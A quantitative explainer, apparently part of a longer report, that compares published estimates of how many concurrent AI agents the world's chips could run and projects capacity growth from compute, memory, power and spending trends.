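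An agent that runs code also needs a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that keeps its files and programs separate from everyone else's. Unlike a tool call, a sandbox usually has to stay in place while the model writes, because the next command may depend on the last one. If each sandbox needs 2 gigabytes of memory, 4,140 of them would need 8.3 terabytes. This is about half of the GB200 rack's ordinary memory, which the server also uses for caches that don't fit in HBM.

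An operator can put the environments on separate servers, but those servers use power that "agents per megawatt" excludes. When a coding agent runs commands on a developer's own laptop, the developer supplies the processor and memory. A company that wants to run thousands of agents without a person at each one has to supply the processors and memory itself.

Testers have only begun to measure this part of the system. In June, Artificial Analysis planned to add tests of how fast processors execute tool calls. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) describes an attempt by Tom's Hardware to measure agent workloads on processors without an AI chip. Until such tests mature, a measured count of agents is best read as the number the AI chips could serve if the rest of the system kept up.

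### Getting each request to the right place

Before a request reaches the AI chip, the server's CPUs have to convert its text into tokens. A simple program converts the agent's whole history again at every turn. Quilici and colleagues report that this took 185 milliseconds per request on one set of AgentX sessions. At 690 requests a second, this conversion would keep about 128 cores busy.

Developers of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, cut the time to 11 milliseconds by converting only the new text into tokens. They had to start one token before the new text, because the end of the old text and the start of the new can merge into a single token. The shortcut gave the same result as full conversion at all 1,087 turns they tested. With it, the server would need 8 cores instead of 128.

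The server must also send each request to the chip that holds its session's cache. In one test with the model MiniMax M3, four chips each kept a private quarter of the cache space. With 32 agents, the server found only 29% of the input in the cache, although 96% could have been there. Requests kept going to chips that didn't have their history, and a chip then had to reprocess a session of 300,000 tokens from the start. With 40 agents, throughput was 40% lower than when the chips worked as one group, and the slowest requests waited more than three times as long to start.

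Systems that use separate chips for prefill and decode have to move the cache between them for every request. If the two groups store it in different layouts, one transfer can break up into thousands of small ones. With only five agents, the slowest 1% of these transfers took at least 26.7 seconds. After developers combined the small pieces into larger ones, without changing the chips, the figure fell to 0.125 seconds. With 40 agents, it fell from about 10 seconds to 0.3.

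A speed test can also miss errors in this machinery. In a test with prompts of 127,500 tokens, a model gave the right answer in only 2 of 128 cases because the transfer had put cached data in the wrong positions. After a correction, it got all 128 right. A test that measured only throughput would have counted every agent on the faulty system towards its capacity.

### Rate limits

Customers who use a model over the internet usually reach a rate limit first. Providers cap how many requests or tokens each customer may send per minute, so that one customer can't take up the whole service. An agent that sends 27,000 tokens every six seconds sends 270,000 a minute. Under a hypothetical cap of 10 million input tokens a minute, a customer could run 37 such agents. If 96% of the input came from the cache and the provider didn't count cached tokens, the same cap would allow about 925.

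## Estimates of how many agents the world's chips could run

Forecasters can estimate how many agents a company or the world could run by multiplying the number of agents one chip serves by the number of chips. Measurements of agents per chip only appeared in 2026, so earlier forecasters had to start from other quantities, such as the amount of computation a brain does or the number of tokens a company produces in a day. Their totals range from about 100,000 to nearly 2 billion, but they cover different chips and count different things.

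### Dividing by the human brain

The crudest method treats a chip as a fraction of a brain:

workers = operations per second the chips can do ÷ operations per second in a brain

In October 2025, Epoch AI divided the computing speed of OpenAI's chips by that of a human brain, as a contrast to its own method. It estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s. The H100 was the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and forecasters use "H100-equivalents" to add up chips of different speeds. Chips reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed in inference, so Epoch AI put the total at about 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is equivalent to about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its main estimate of 7 million, but it is only 60 to 70 times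 smaller.

The figure for the brain is itself a guess. If 10¹⁴ operations a second were enough, the same chips would make 1.2 million workers.

The bigger problem is that a language model needs less arithmetic than a brain to produce the same amount of text. Human thought at 380 words a minute is about 8.3 tokens a second, so 10¹⁵ operations a second is 120 trillion operations per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 0.1 and 0.6 trillion per token. The brain method therefore assigns each AI worker 200 to 1,200 times as much arithmetic as GPT-5 needs to write at the speed of human thought. Some of that gap may be justified, since a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a human one, but the method gives no way to tell how much.

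### Running copies on the training hardware

When a company finishes training a model, it has at least the chips it trained the model on. If it switches all of them to inference, the number of copies is:

copies = (training operations ÷ training time) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this to GPT-4 in 2023. He started from a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which is 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. OpenAI hadn't published the model's size, so he used a rule of thumb that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per weight. That gives 500 billion weights. At two operations per weight, each token takes a trillion operations, so the training chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each copy 10 tokens a second, a generous rate for everything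 a person thinks, says and writes, and got 300,000 copies.

The formula gets simpler if one writes out where the training operations come from. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, while inference takes two per weight for each token written. The number of weights cancels:

tokens per second = 3 × training tokens ÷ training time in seconds

With 10 trillion training tokens and 115 days, this again gives 3 million tokens a second. So the number of copies rises with the amount of training text but not with the size of the model, because the company needed proportionally more chips to train a bigger model. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each use ten times as much text as the model before, so his count rose tenfold each time, to 3 million and then 30 million copies.

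That result depends on models growing along with their training text. Suppose a company did a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, about the largest that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. If the 20-to-1 rule held, the company could run about 28 million copies at 10 tokens a second. If better algorithms instead kept the compute needed per token at Davidson's figure for GPT-4, the company could run 2.3 billion copies.

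The method also assumes that chips do arithmetic as efficiently in inference as in training. Training commonly reaches 30 to 40% of a chip's rated speed. If inference reaches only 5%, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, the estimated number of agents falls by a factor of six to eight. The formula includes only arithmetic, so it doesn't account for a shortage of memory.

A more basic objection is that a model can run on chips other than the ones used to train it. If a company's agents could do any remote job, the company could outbid nearly every other customer for rented chips. Rival companies would probably train similar models soon after, and anyone who stole the weights could run copies elsewhere. Defenders of the method reply that in the first months many chips would be committed under long contracts, competitors would keep their own, and a government might restrict where the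 model ran.

The training-run method is reasonable for the weeks after a model is finished, but it's a poor guide to how many agents the world could run, because it counts only the chips used to train one model. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that a leading company would have 9% of the world's AI compute in late 2025 and would use 40% of that for training. One training run would then occupy 3.6% of the world's AI chips, and using all of them would allow 28 times as many copies. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

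### Memory bandwidth in the AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research during 2027. To work out how many AI researchers OpenBrain could run, Dean started from memory capacity and bandwidth:

sessions per chip = memory left after the weights ÷ cache per session

tokens per second for each session = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights + all caches)

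The chip is a hypothetical one that Dean expected the leading company to design for its own inference by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. This one "chip" would have somewhat more of both than the whole 72-chip GB200 rack. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes in four-bit numbers. Dean set aside another 1.8 terabytes for other uses, which leaves 11 for caches. At 25 gigabytes for a session of 20,000 tokens, 440 sessions fit. Each step reads the weights and caches, 16 terabytes in total, so each session gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips would run 440,000 copies at that speed.

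The company could also run fewer, faster agents. If it spread the model over ten chips and served ten sessions, each step would read 5.3 terabytes with ten times the bandwidth, and each session would get 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips would then run 1,000 agents. Making the agents 30 times as fast would reduce their number by a factor of 440 and the total output by a factor of about 15.

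Dean assumed that OpenBrain would settle somewhere in between:

| Quarter of 2027 | Hypothetical chips | Weights in the model | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 |

The summary of the same forecast gives about a million copies for the end of 2027, each producing 500 words a second. That is roughly 670 tokens a second, so the summary implies 2.6 times as much total output as the table.

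These copies use 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. Dean kept the share low because more AI researchers would have too few chips left for their experiments. Dividing the number of copies by 0.06 doesn't give the number of agents the whole company could run, because Dean assigned the special inference chips mostly to running these copies.

Some of Dean's memory assumptions already look wrong. A cache of 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens is 1.25 megabytes per token, about 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs. But 20,000 tokens is a short session by current standards. A 129,000-token session on Kimi takes 4.5 gigabytes, so by that comparison Dean's cache per session is only about five and a half times too large. The chip's stated memory of 17.8 terabytes also conflicts with a footnote, which describes 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes each, or 8.6 terabytes in total. With 8.6 terabytes, only about 75 sessions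 would fit alongside the model's weights.

### How AI 2027's inputs have turned out

Nobody can check the agent counts until 2027, but Dean also gave figures for 2025 and 2026. He gave two values for some of these figures in different parts of the forecast.

| Input | Dean's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 15 million |
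| Power for AI data centres at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | Over 10 gigawatts |
| Leading company's compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents on average | About 1.1 million at OpenAI in autumn |
| Leading company's compute spending in 2025 | $12.5 or $16 billion | About $13 billion a year at OpenAI in the middle of the year |
| Leading company's compute spending in 2026 | $30 or $40 billion | Nearly $40 billion a year at Anthropic in the third quarter |
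| Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $45 billion, reaching a rate of $50 billion a year by December | A rate of $65 billion at Anthropic and $40 billion at OpenAI by October |

The outcomes for world compute and power come from Epoch AI's January 2026 count, as reported by The Decoder. The count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so chips from other makers could account for part of the shortfall. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's work on digital workers. The estimate of Anthropic's spending comes from Epoch AI's *Publications*, and the revenue rates come from Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

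Dean's numbers for 2025 were a little high. Dean's 9% share for OpenAI of 18 million H100-equivalents would have been 1.6 million in the second half of the year, which is above Epoch AI's 90% interval of 0.8 to 1.4 million. OpenAI's 1.1 million appears to match the forecast average for the year, but a growing company should be above its yearly average by autumn.

Computing capacity seems to have caught up with Dean's forecast in 2026. Dean forecast 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a pace that would turn 15 million into 39 million. Dean assumed long-run growth of only 2.25-fold a year, while Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales of new chips have grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to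 Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

Shipments also roughly match Dean's forecast that 25 million H100-equivalents would be produced in 2026, or about 6 million a quarter. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s.

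The forecast underestimated revenue. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leading company, but Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's by October. Which company leads matters little for counting agents, because the method only requires one company with a large share of the world's chips.

The hardware part of *AI 2027* has held up well, but the number of agents depends on a chip that didn't exist when Dean wrote and a model whose size he guessed. Evidence about spending and power can't test either assumption.

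### Counting tokens

Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI from October 2025 avoids the brain and the details of the chips. It starts from how much text the company's models produce:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens equal to one person's working day

Epoch AI estimated the daily tokens in two ways. The first divides the hardware's 10²⁵ operations a day by 0.1 to 0.6 trillion operations per token, which gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens, although the article states the range as 10 to 100 trillion. The second starts from ChatGPT's usage, which was 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025 and would have reached about 4 billion by September at the previous year's growth rate. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for software that uses the models directly, which makes 20 trillion. Its combined median is 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Google reported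 that its models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, although the article gives 35 trillion.

Dividing 19 trillion by the two exchange rates gives very different workforces:

| What equals one person's day | Tokens | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of human thinking | 240,000 | 79 million |
| Eight hours of software tasks, at GPT-5's most economical | 800,000 | 24 million |
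| Eight hours of software tasks, at GPT-5's least economical | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the approaches into a median of 7 million agents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The two software results alone would give almost the same median, since their geometric mean is 7.5 million. The thinking-speed rate mostly raises the upper end of the range.

The number of concurrent sessions depends on how fast each session writes. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million a second, so if each session wrote 35 tokens a second, OpenAI would have had about 6.3 million sessions writing at any moment. This is close to the 7 million digital workers only because of the assumed speed. At 70 tokens a second, there would be half as many sessions but the same number of digital workers.

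The token method is especially problematic for agents because they read far more tokens than they write. At the median step in the TraceLab recordings, counting every token the model processed would give more than 500 times as many digital workers as counting only the tokens it wrote. The choice makes much less difference for chat messages. To apply the method to a company's token total, a forecaster needs to know what share is input, but companies often publish only the total.

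How many people an agent equals also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees. It estimates that they could produce as much code and text as 68 to 680 million people, because models write 10 to 100 times as fast. But they are no faster than people at operating ordinary desktop software, and may be slower. On OSWorld, a test of such work, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 72.7% of tasks and humans at 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. For this kind of work, the 6.8 million agents could therefore equal fewer than 6.8 million people.

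### Counting memory chips

Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026 is the most direct of the group, because it counts hardware and then multiplies by what the hardware can serve:

concurrent agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

Li and Bye explain that the number of chips comes from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. The result is 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models. Stewart gives 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5. The same hardware would support about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most efficient of the five models that Epoch AI compared.

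Memory is a better starting point than computing capacity because the two grow at different rates. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as its eight-bit computing capacity. A forecast that scaled up last year's number of agents by the growth in computing capacity alone would have been too low by almost half.

#### Checking the 1.9 billion

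A reader can test the DeepSeek figure against NVIDIA's launch result for the same model, 57.5 agents per GB300 chip and 61,400 per megawatt of accelerator power:

1.9 billion ÷ 57.5 = 33 million GB300-equivalents

1.9 billion ÷ 61,400 = 31,000 megawatts, or 31 gigawatts

The estimate of 33 million GB300s is close to Dean's forecast of chip production. He expected the industry to produce 96 million H100-equivalents from 2025 through 2027, and he counted a chip of the GB300's generation as about 2.5. By that ratio, 33 million GB300s are about 83 million H100-equivalents, 14% below his forecast. The power requirement is also plausible. If accelerators used 60% of a data centre's electricity, 31 gigawatts of accelerator power would require 52 gigawatts for the sites as a whole. Dean forecast 62 gigawatts for all AI data centres at the end of 2027, including those with older chips.

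These checks assume that Epoch AI used a service level like the one behind NVIDIA's figure, most likely a minimum of 30 tokens a second. At a minimum of 20 tokens a second, the GB300 served 91,507 agents per megawatt, so 1.9 billion agents would need only about 22 million chips and 21 gigawatts. Those chips amount to 55 million H100-equivalents, which is much further from Dean's number.

Memory shipments are another check on the estimate. At about 280 gigabytes per chip, 33 million GB300s hold around 9 billion gigabytes. If memory makers' shipments for the three years total much less than that, the estimate is too high.

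#### Why frontier models give so many fewer

If the same 33 million chips ran frontier models instead of DeepSeek, each chip would serve between one and five agents rather than 57.5. A chip running Fable 5 would serve one or two, so a rack that serves 4,140 DeepSeek agents would serve between 65 and 130 Fable 5 agents. A frontier agent would use between 180 and 940 watts of accelerator power, compared with about 16 watts for a DeepSeek agent.

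Frontier models are probably larger and may have bigger caches, and both reduce the number of agents per chip. But part of the gap could come from how the estimates were made. Outsiders can measure how a chip serves DeepSeek V4 Pro because its weights are public. They can't do this for closed models, so Epoch AI combined serving benchmarks with the cost of an hour of agent use.

Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If 20% of the estimated 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents ran all year, that revenue would come to about $50 per agent-hour at both ends of the range. This suggests that the main estimate is based on roughly that price for Fable 5. Any estimate of the number of agents that treats the whole price as the cost of the chips will be too low, because the price also includes the seller's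 profit.

#### Uncertainty in the hardware

The number of chips is uncertain even for past years. Chipmakers seldom say how many they sell, so Epoch AI divides revenue by an estimated average price. Nvidia's financial reports also combine the H100 and the H200, which have different amounts of memory. To separate them, Epoch AI models the changeover with a curve fitted to six public data points. The figures for 2027 are all projections, and Li and Bye warn that slow data centre construction could delay the use of chips that have already shipped.

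A larger adjustment is needed because the estimate assigns all of this hardware to agents, while companies also need chips for training, experiments and other services. If only 20% of the hardware ran agents, the frontier range would fall to between 7 and 34 million, and the DeepSeek figure to 380 million. These figures don't account for whether customers would want that many agents.

### From sessions to full-time workers

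Li and Bye convert agents into workers by dividing the hours in a week by those of a full-time employee:

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time workers per agent

Multiplying 33 million and 171 million agents by 4.2 gives about 140 million and 720 million workers, the range Stewart reports. Li and Bye round the upper figure to 700 million. The same multiplication converts the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents to about 8 billion workers. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, so even the lowest estimate represents more hours of work than all of them do combined.

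The conversion holds only if every agent has work at all hours of the week. In the TraceLab recordings, 92% of session time was spent waiting for a human. A session that worked for the remaining 8% of the week would work 13 hours, about a third of a full-time job. An agent that people supervise closely is therefore equivalent to far fewer than 4.2 workers, even counting only hours worked.

Hours also give a different answer from tokens. Suppose an agent runs all day, spends 40% of its time writing and 60% waiting for tools, and writes at 35 tokens a second. It produces about 1.2 million tokens a day. Here is what that agent is worth under each conversion:

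| Conversion | Human workers per agent |
|---|---|
| Hours in a week | 4.2 |
| Tokens at the speed of human thought | 5 |
| Tokens that GPT-5 needs for software tasks | 0.15 to 1.5 |

At the software rate, an agent working around the clock might do less than a sixth of one person's work. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the rate for current models could be quite different. But the comparison shows that the true figure could be far lower than 4.2, which seems like a cautious minimum only because people tend to assume that an agent achieves at least as much in an hour as a person does.

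Multiplying OpenAI's 7 million digital workers by 4.2 would also be a mistake, because the total already includes the agents' longer hours. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing a full day's tokens by the tokens equivalent to an eight-hour human workday.

### Why the totals are so far apart

The table divides each estimate by the amount of hardware it covers to make them comparable. For GPT-4, that is the number of H100s that could do the same training at 35% of their rated speed. For the 2026 estimates, it is the 83 million H100-equivalents from the check above.

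| Estimate | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Result | What it counts | Result per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain method, OpenAI in 2025 | 480,000 | 116,000 | Brains' worth of arithmetic | 0.24 |
| Davidson, GPT-4's training chips | 8,600 | 300,000 | Copies at 10 tokens a second | 35 |
| Dean, 6% of one company in late 2027 | 1 million | 600,000 | Copies at 430 tokens a second | 0.6 |
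| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | Digital workers | 15 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 83 million | 33 to 171 million | Concurrent agents | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83 million | 1.9 billion | Concurrent agents | 23 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 16,000 in total but about 150 per H100-equivalent, so much of the disagreement is just about which chips to include. The chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 amount to more than 170 times what OpenAI used for inference in 2025.

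Among the remaining assumptions, the choice of model has the largest effect on the number of sessions. Replacing a frontier model with DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the count by 11 to 58. Headlines about "billions of agents" almost always depend on this substitution.

Counts of copies can be compared only if we know how fast each copy runs. Davidson's copies write 10 tokens a second and Dean's write 430, so one of Dean's agents produces as much text as 43 of Davidson's. Davidson's count per chip is high partly because his copies are slower and partly because he left out memory.

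When a single company's total is expressed in human workers, the conversion rate matters as much as the hardware. Changing the rate while keeping the same chips moves Epoch AI's result for OpenAI from 2.4 million to 79 million, a factor of 33.

Dean's 0.6 copies per H100-equivalent is within the range of 0.4 to 2.1 implied by Epoch AI's frontier estimate, although the two estimates were made 18 months apart using different methods. The agreement is partly luck, because Dean assumed very fast agents and large caches, which lower the count, but also short sessions and chips with twice the usual bandwidth for their computing power, which raise it. Better evidence would have to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which know how many agents each of their chips serves but haven't published the number.

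## Turning capacity trends into dates

An estimate of how many agents the world's chips can run becomes a forecast when the forecaster adds a growth rate. If capacity grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. Setting g^t equal to F, the total increase needed, gives the time required:

t = ln(F) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold increase, ln(F) is 2.30. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, ln(g) is 1.22, so the increase takes about 1.9 years. It takes 1.5 years if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. Setting F to 2 gives the doubling time, which is 6.8 months at 3.4-fold a year.

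Fast growth makes dates less sensitive to errors in the starting count. At 3.4-fold a year, a forecaster who overestimates today's capacity by a factor of two gets the date wrong by less than seven months. Errors in the growth rate matter more for distant targets. A thousandfold increase takes 4.5 years at 4.6-fold a year and 7.5 years at 2.5-fold.

### Why the measured trends differ

Published growth rates for AI hardware range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year, because they measure different things over different periods.

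| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | Emberson |
| Computing capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | You |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.1-fold | 1.6 years | Epoch AI |
| Total 8-bit computing capacity, over one recent year | 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | Li |
| Capacity to run agents, over the same year | 4.6-fold | 1.5 years | Li |

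Sales of new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and have grown more slowly since, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 3.3-fold annual trend in total capacity includes that surge, so it will probably overstate future growth. Suppose the world starts a year with 1 unit of capacity and adds 2, tripling the total, as roughly happened in 2025. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year, the next year adds 5 units and brings the total to 8, a 2.7-fold increase. The year after adds 12.5 units, and the total grows 2.6-fold. Because growth in the total keeps falling towards 2.5-fold, a tenfold increase from 3 units takes 2.4 years, compared with 1.9 years at 3.3-fold growth. Li's measurement of 2.6-fold growth fits this pattern.

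Epoch AI found some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but it wasn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Memory bandwidth has grown faster than computing capacity because chip designers have added memory faster than arithmetic speed. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 76% more memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do, so an H200 counts as one H100 even though it can hold more agents. When Epoch AI multiplied chip shipments by each chip's bandwidth, it found that total bandwidth grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

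If bandwidth keeps growing faster than computing power, computing power will eventually become the limit. Epoch AI therefore expects the number of tokens the world can produce, with a fixed model and context length, to grow 3.4-fold a year in the long run, which was its May 2026 estimate of growth in computing power. Growth could be closer to 4.1-fold a year while bandwidth is the limit, especially for long requests, but Epoch AI found little difference between short and long requests in its detailed model.

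The 4.6-fold figure is the most relevant to agents because the index behind it accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. But it covers only one year, which may have been unusual. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to make up most new spending. The switch to Blackwell probably caused part of the 4.6-fold growth. Rubin could produce another jump, but until there are more years of data, 4.6 is better used as a high case than as the expected rate.

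The right trend depends on what is being forecast. Total computing capacity suits questions about training, which uses a lot of arithmetic. Quarterly sales suit questions about the next year's supply, and they show a slowdown before total capacity does. Memory bandwidth suits questions about how fast chips can generate text for users with long contexts. For the number of concurrent agents, 3.4-fold growth is a reasonable central rate, with 2.5-fold and 4.6-fold as the low and high rates.

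### The same model or the same performance

All these rates are for agents that keep running the same model. A forecaster might also ask when the world could run a billion agents as capable as today's best, using whatever model is cheapest by then. The number of agents the world can run at that level of capability grows much faster, because newer models reach the same performance with less hardware. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

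Some of that fall comes from cheaper computing, so multiplying the full 13-fold fall by the growth in computing capacity would count the same improvement twice. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of 8.7 for better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of agents of a given quality that the world could run would grow about 22-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nine months.

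That rate is probably too fast. Epoch AI's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and a small model can match a larger one on such tests but still fail in a long agent session. Prices also fall when profit margins shrink, which doesn't let a chip serve any more agents.

If companies always run their newest and largest models, the number of agents running at once could grow more slowly than the hardware, because each new model may need more memory and computing per agent.

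### Limits on making chips

Chipmakers can expand quickly as long as they can take supplies from other industries. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and over 90% of the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. AI companies can still outbid makers of phones and laptops for dies, but they already use almost all the memory and packaging, so further growth depends on new factories and on getting more out of each chip.

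Growth in computing capacity depends on better chips as well as more packaging. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Its packaging capacity therefore grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. New computing capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so chipmakers must have got more computing power out of each wafer. If packaging growth slows again, chip designs will have to improve faster to keep computing capacity on trend.

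These supplies also give early warning. Manufacturers need the memory at least eight weeks before a chip ships, and the chip typically goes into use in a data centre one to two quarters after that. A memory shortage today would reduce the number of agents that can run at once about five to eight months later.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) may also limit how many agents can run at once. Quartz (2026) reports that AMD, which makes both CPUs and AI chips, sees agent systems moving towards one CPU per AI chip. Chatbots needed only one CPU for every four or eight AI chips.

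### Power, buildings and export rules

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Most of the gigawatt sites that will be running at the end of 2028 must already be under construction, so a forecaster can check the next two years of growth against known projects. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025.

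Smaller sites can open sooner. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports a claim by the chip company Positron AI that modular data centres can start producing tokens in 90 to 120 days. But that period starts only when the operator has land and power, and power is often the harder of the two to get. Permit problems can also stop a project late. *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI* (Linford, 2026) reports that Belgian authorities halted work on a nearly finished Google site in November after its permit was revoked.

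A constant delay between the sale and use of chips makes every date later by the same amount but doesn't change the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were operating by then if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

A lengthening delay does more harm because it also slows the growth of operating capacity. Suppose sold capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year while the delay lengthens from one quarter to two. Operating capacity then gets only nine months of growth that year, so it doubles. Once the delay stops lengthening, growth returns to 2.5-fold a year, but operating capacity reaches every later level three months later than it otherwise would have.

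Export rules mainly affect where agents run. According to Epoch AI, a January 2026 US rule caps H200 exports to China at half of the chip's cumulative US sales. If memory limits total production, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China will usually go to another buyer, so the world total changes little. A forecast for China alone needs its own growth rate. Stewart reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

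### How long spending can keep growing

The growth in new capacity is roughly the growth in spending multiplied by the improvement in what each dollar buys. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and chip performance per dollar rises 49%:

1.70 × 1.49 = 2.5

This matches the measured growth in quarterly sales and shows how heavily the trend relies on spending. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that five large companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

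If spending stopped growing, capacity would still rise, because companies would keep adding chips and each year's chips would be better. Suppose spending goes flat in the earlier example when the world has 8 units, 5 of them added in the past year. Additions then grow only 1.49-fold a year, and the total grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. A tenfold increase takes 4.4 years instead of 2.5. Growth would be even slower if the calculation included old chips wearing out.

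### How companies divide their chips

A company's capacity can grow faster than the world's if its share grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together they used 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI computing capacity. Even with Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, open models and other uses such as recommending videos and advertisements.

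OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's capacity. For illustration, Epoch AI supposes that their capacity grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, so their share grows by a third each year. At that rate, a 20% share would double in about 2.4 years and reach 80% in 4.8. If the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the more recent figure, their share would reach 80% in 3.2 years. After that, the two companies could grow little faster than the industry. Extrapolating one laboratory's fourfold growth far beyond 2028 therefore assumes either that world production speeds up or that the laboratory takes chips from its closest rivals.

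A company's share of world capacity can also change suddenly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. If Anthropic had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the deal added nearly a third of that amount without changing world capacity.

The split between training and inference is much less certain. Positron AI, which sells inference hardware, puts inference at two-thirds of AI workloads, while Forkast reports 47% for July 2026. These figures may not measure the same thing, and neither gives the share that runs agents. However, a change in the split causes only a one-time shift in a forecast date. Going from 47% to two-thirds would multiply inference capacity by 1.4, equal to between four and five months of growth at 2.6-fold a year. Even if companies stopped training altogether, raising inference's share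 from 47% to 100%, the date would move forward by less than ten months.

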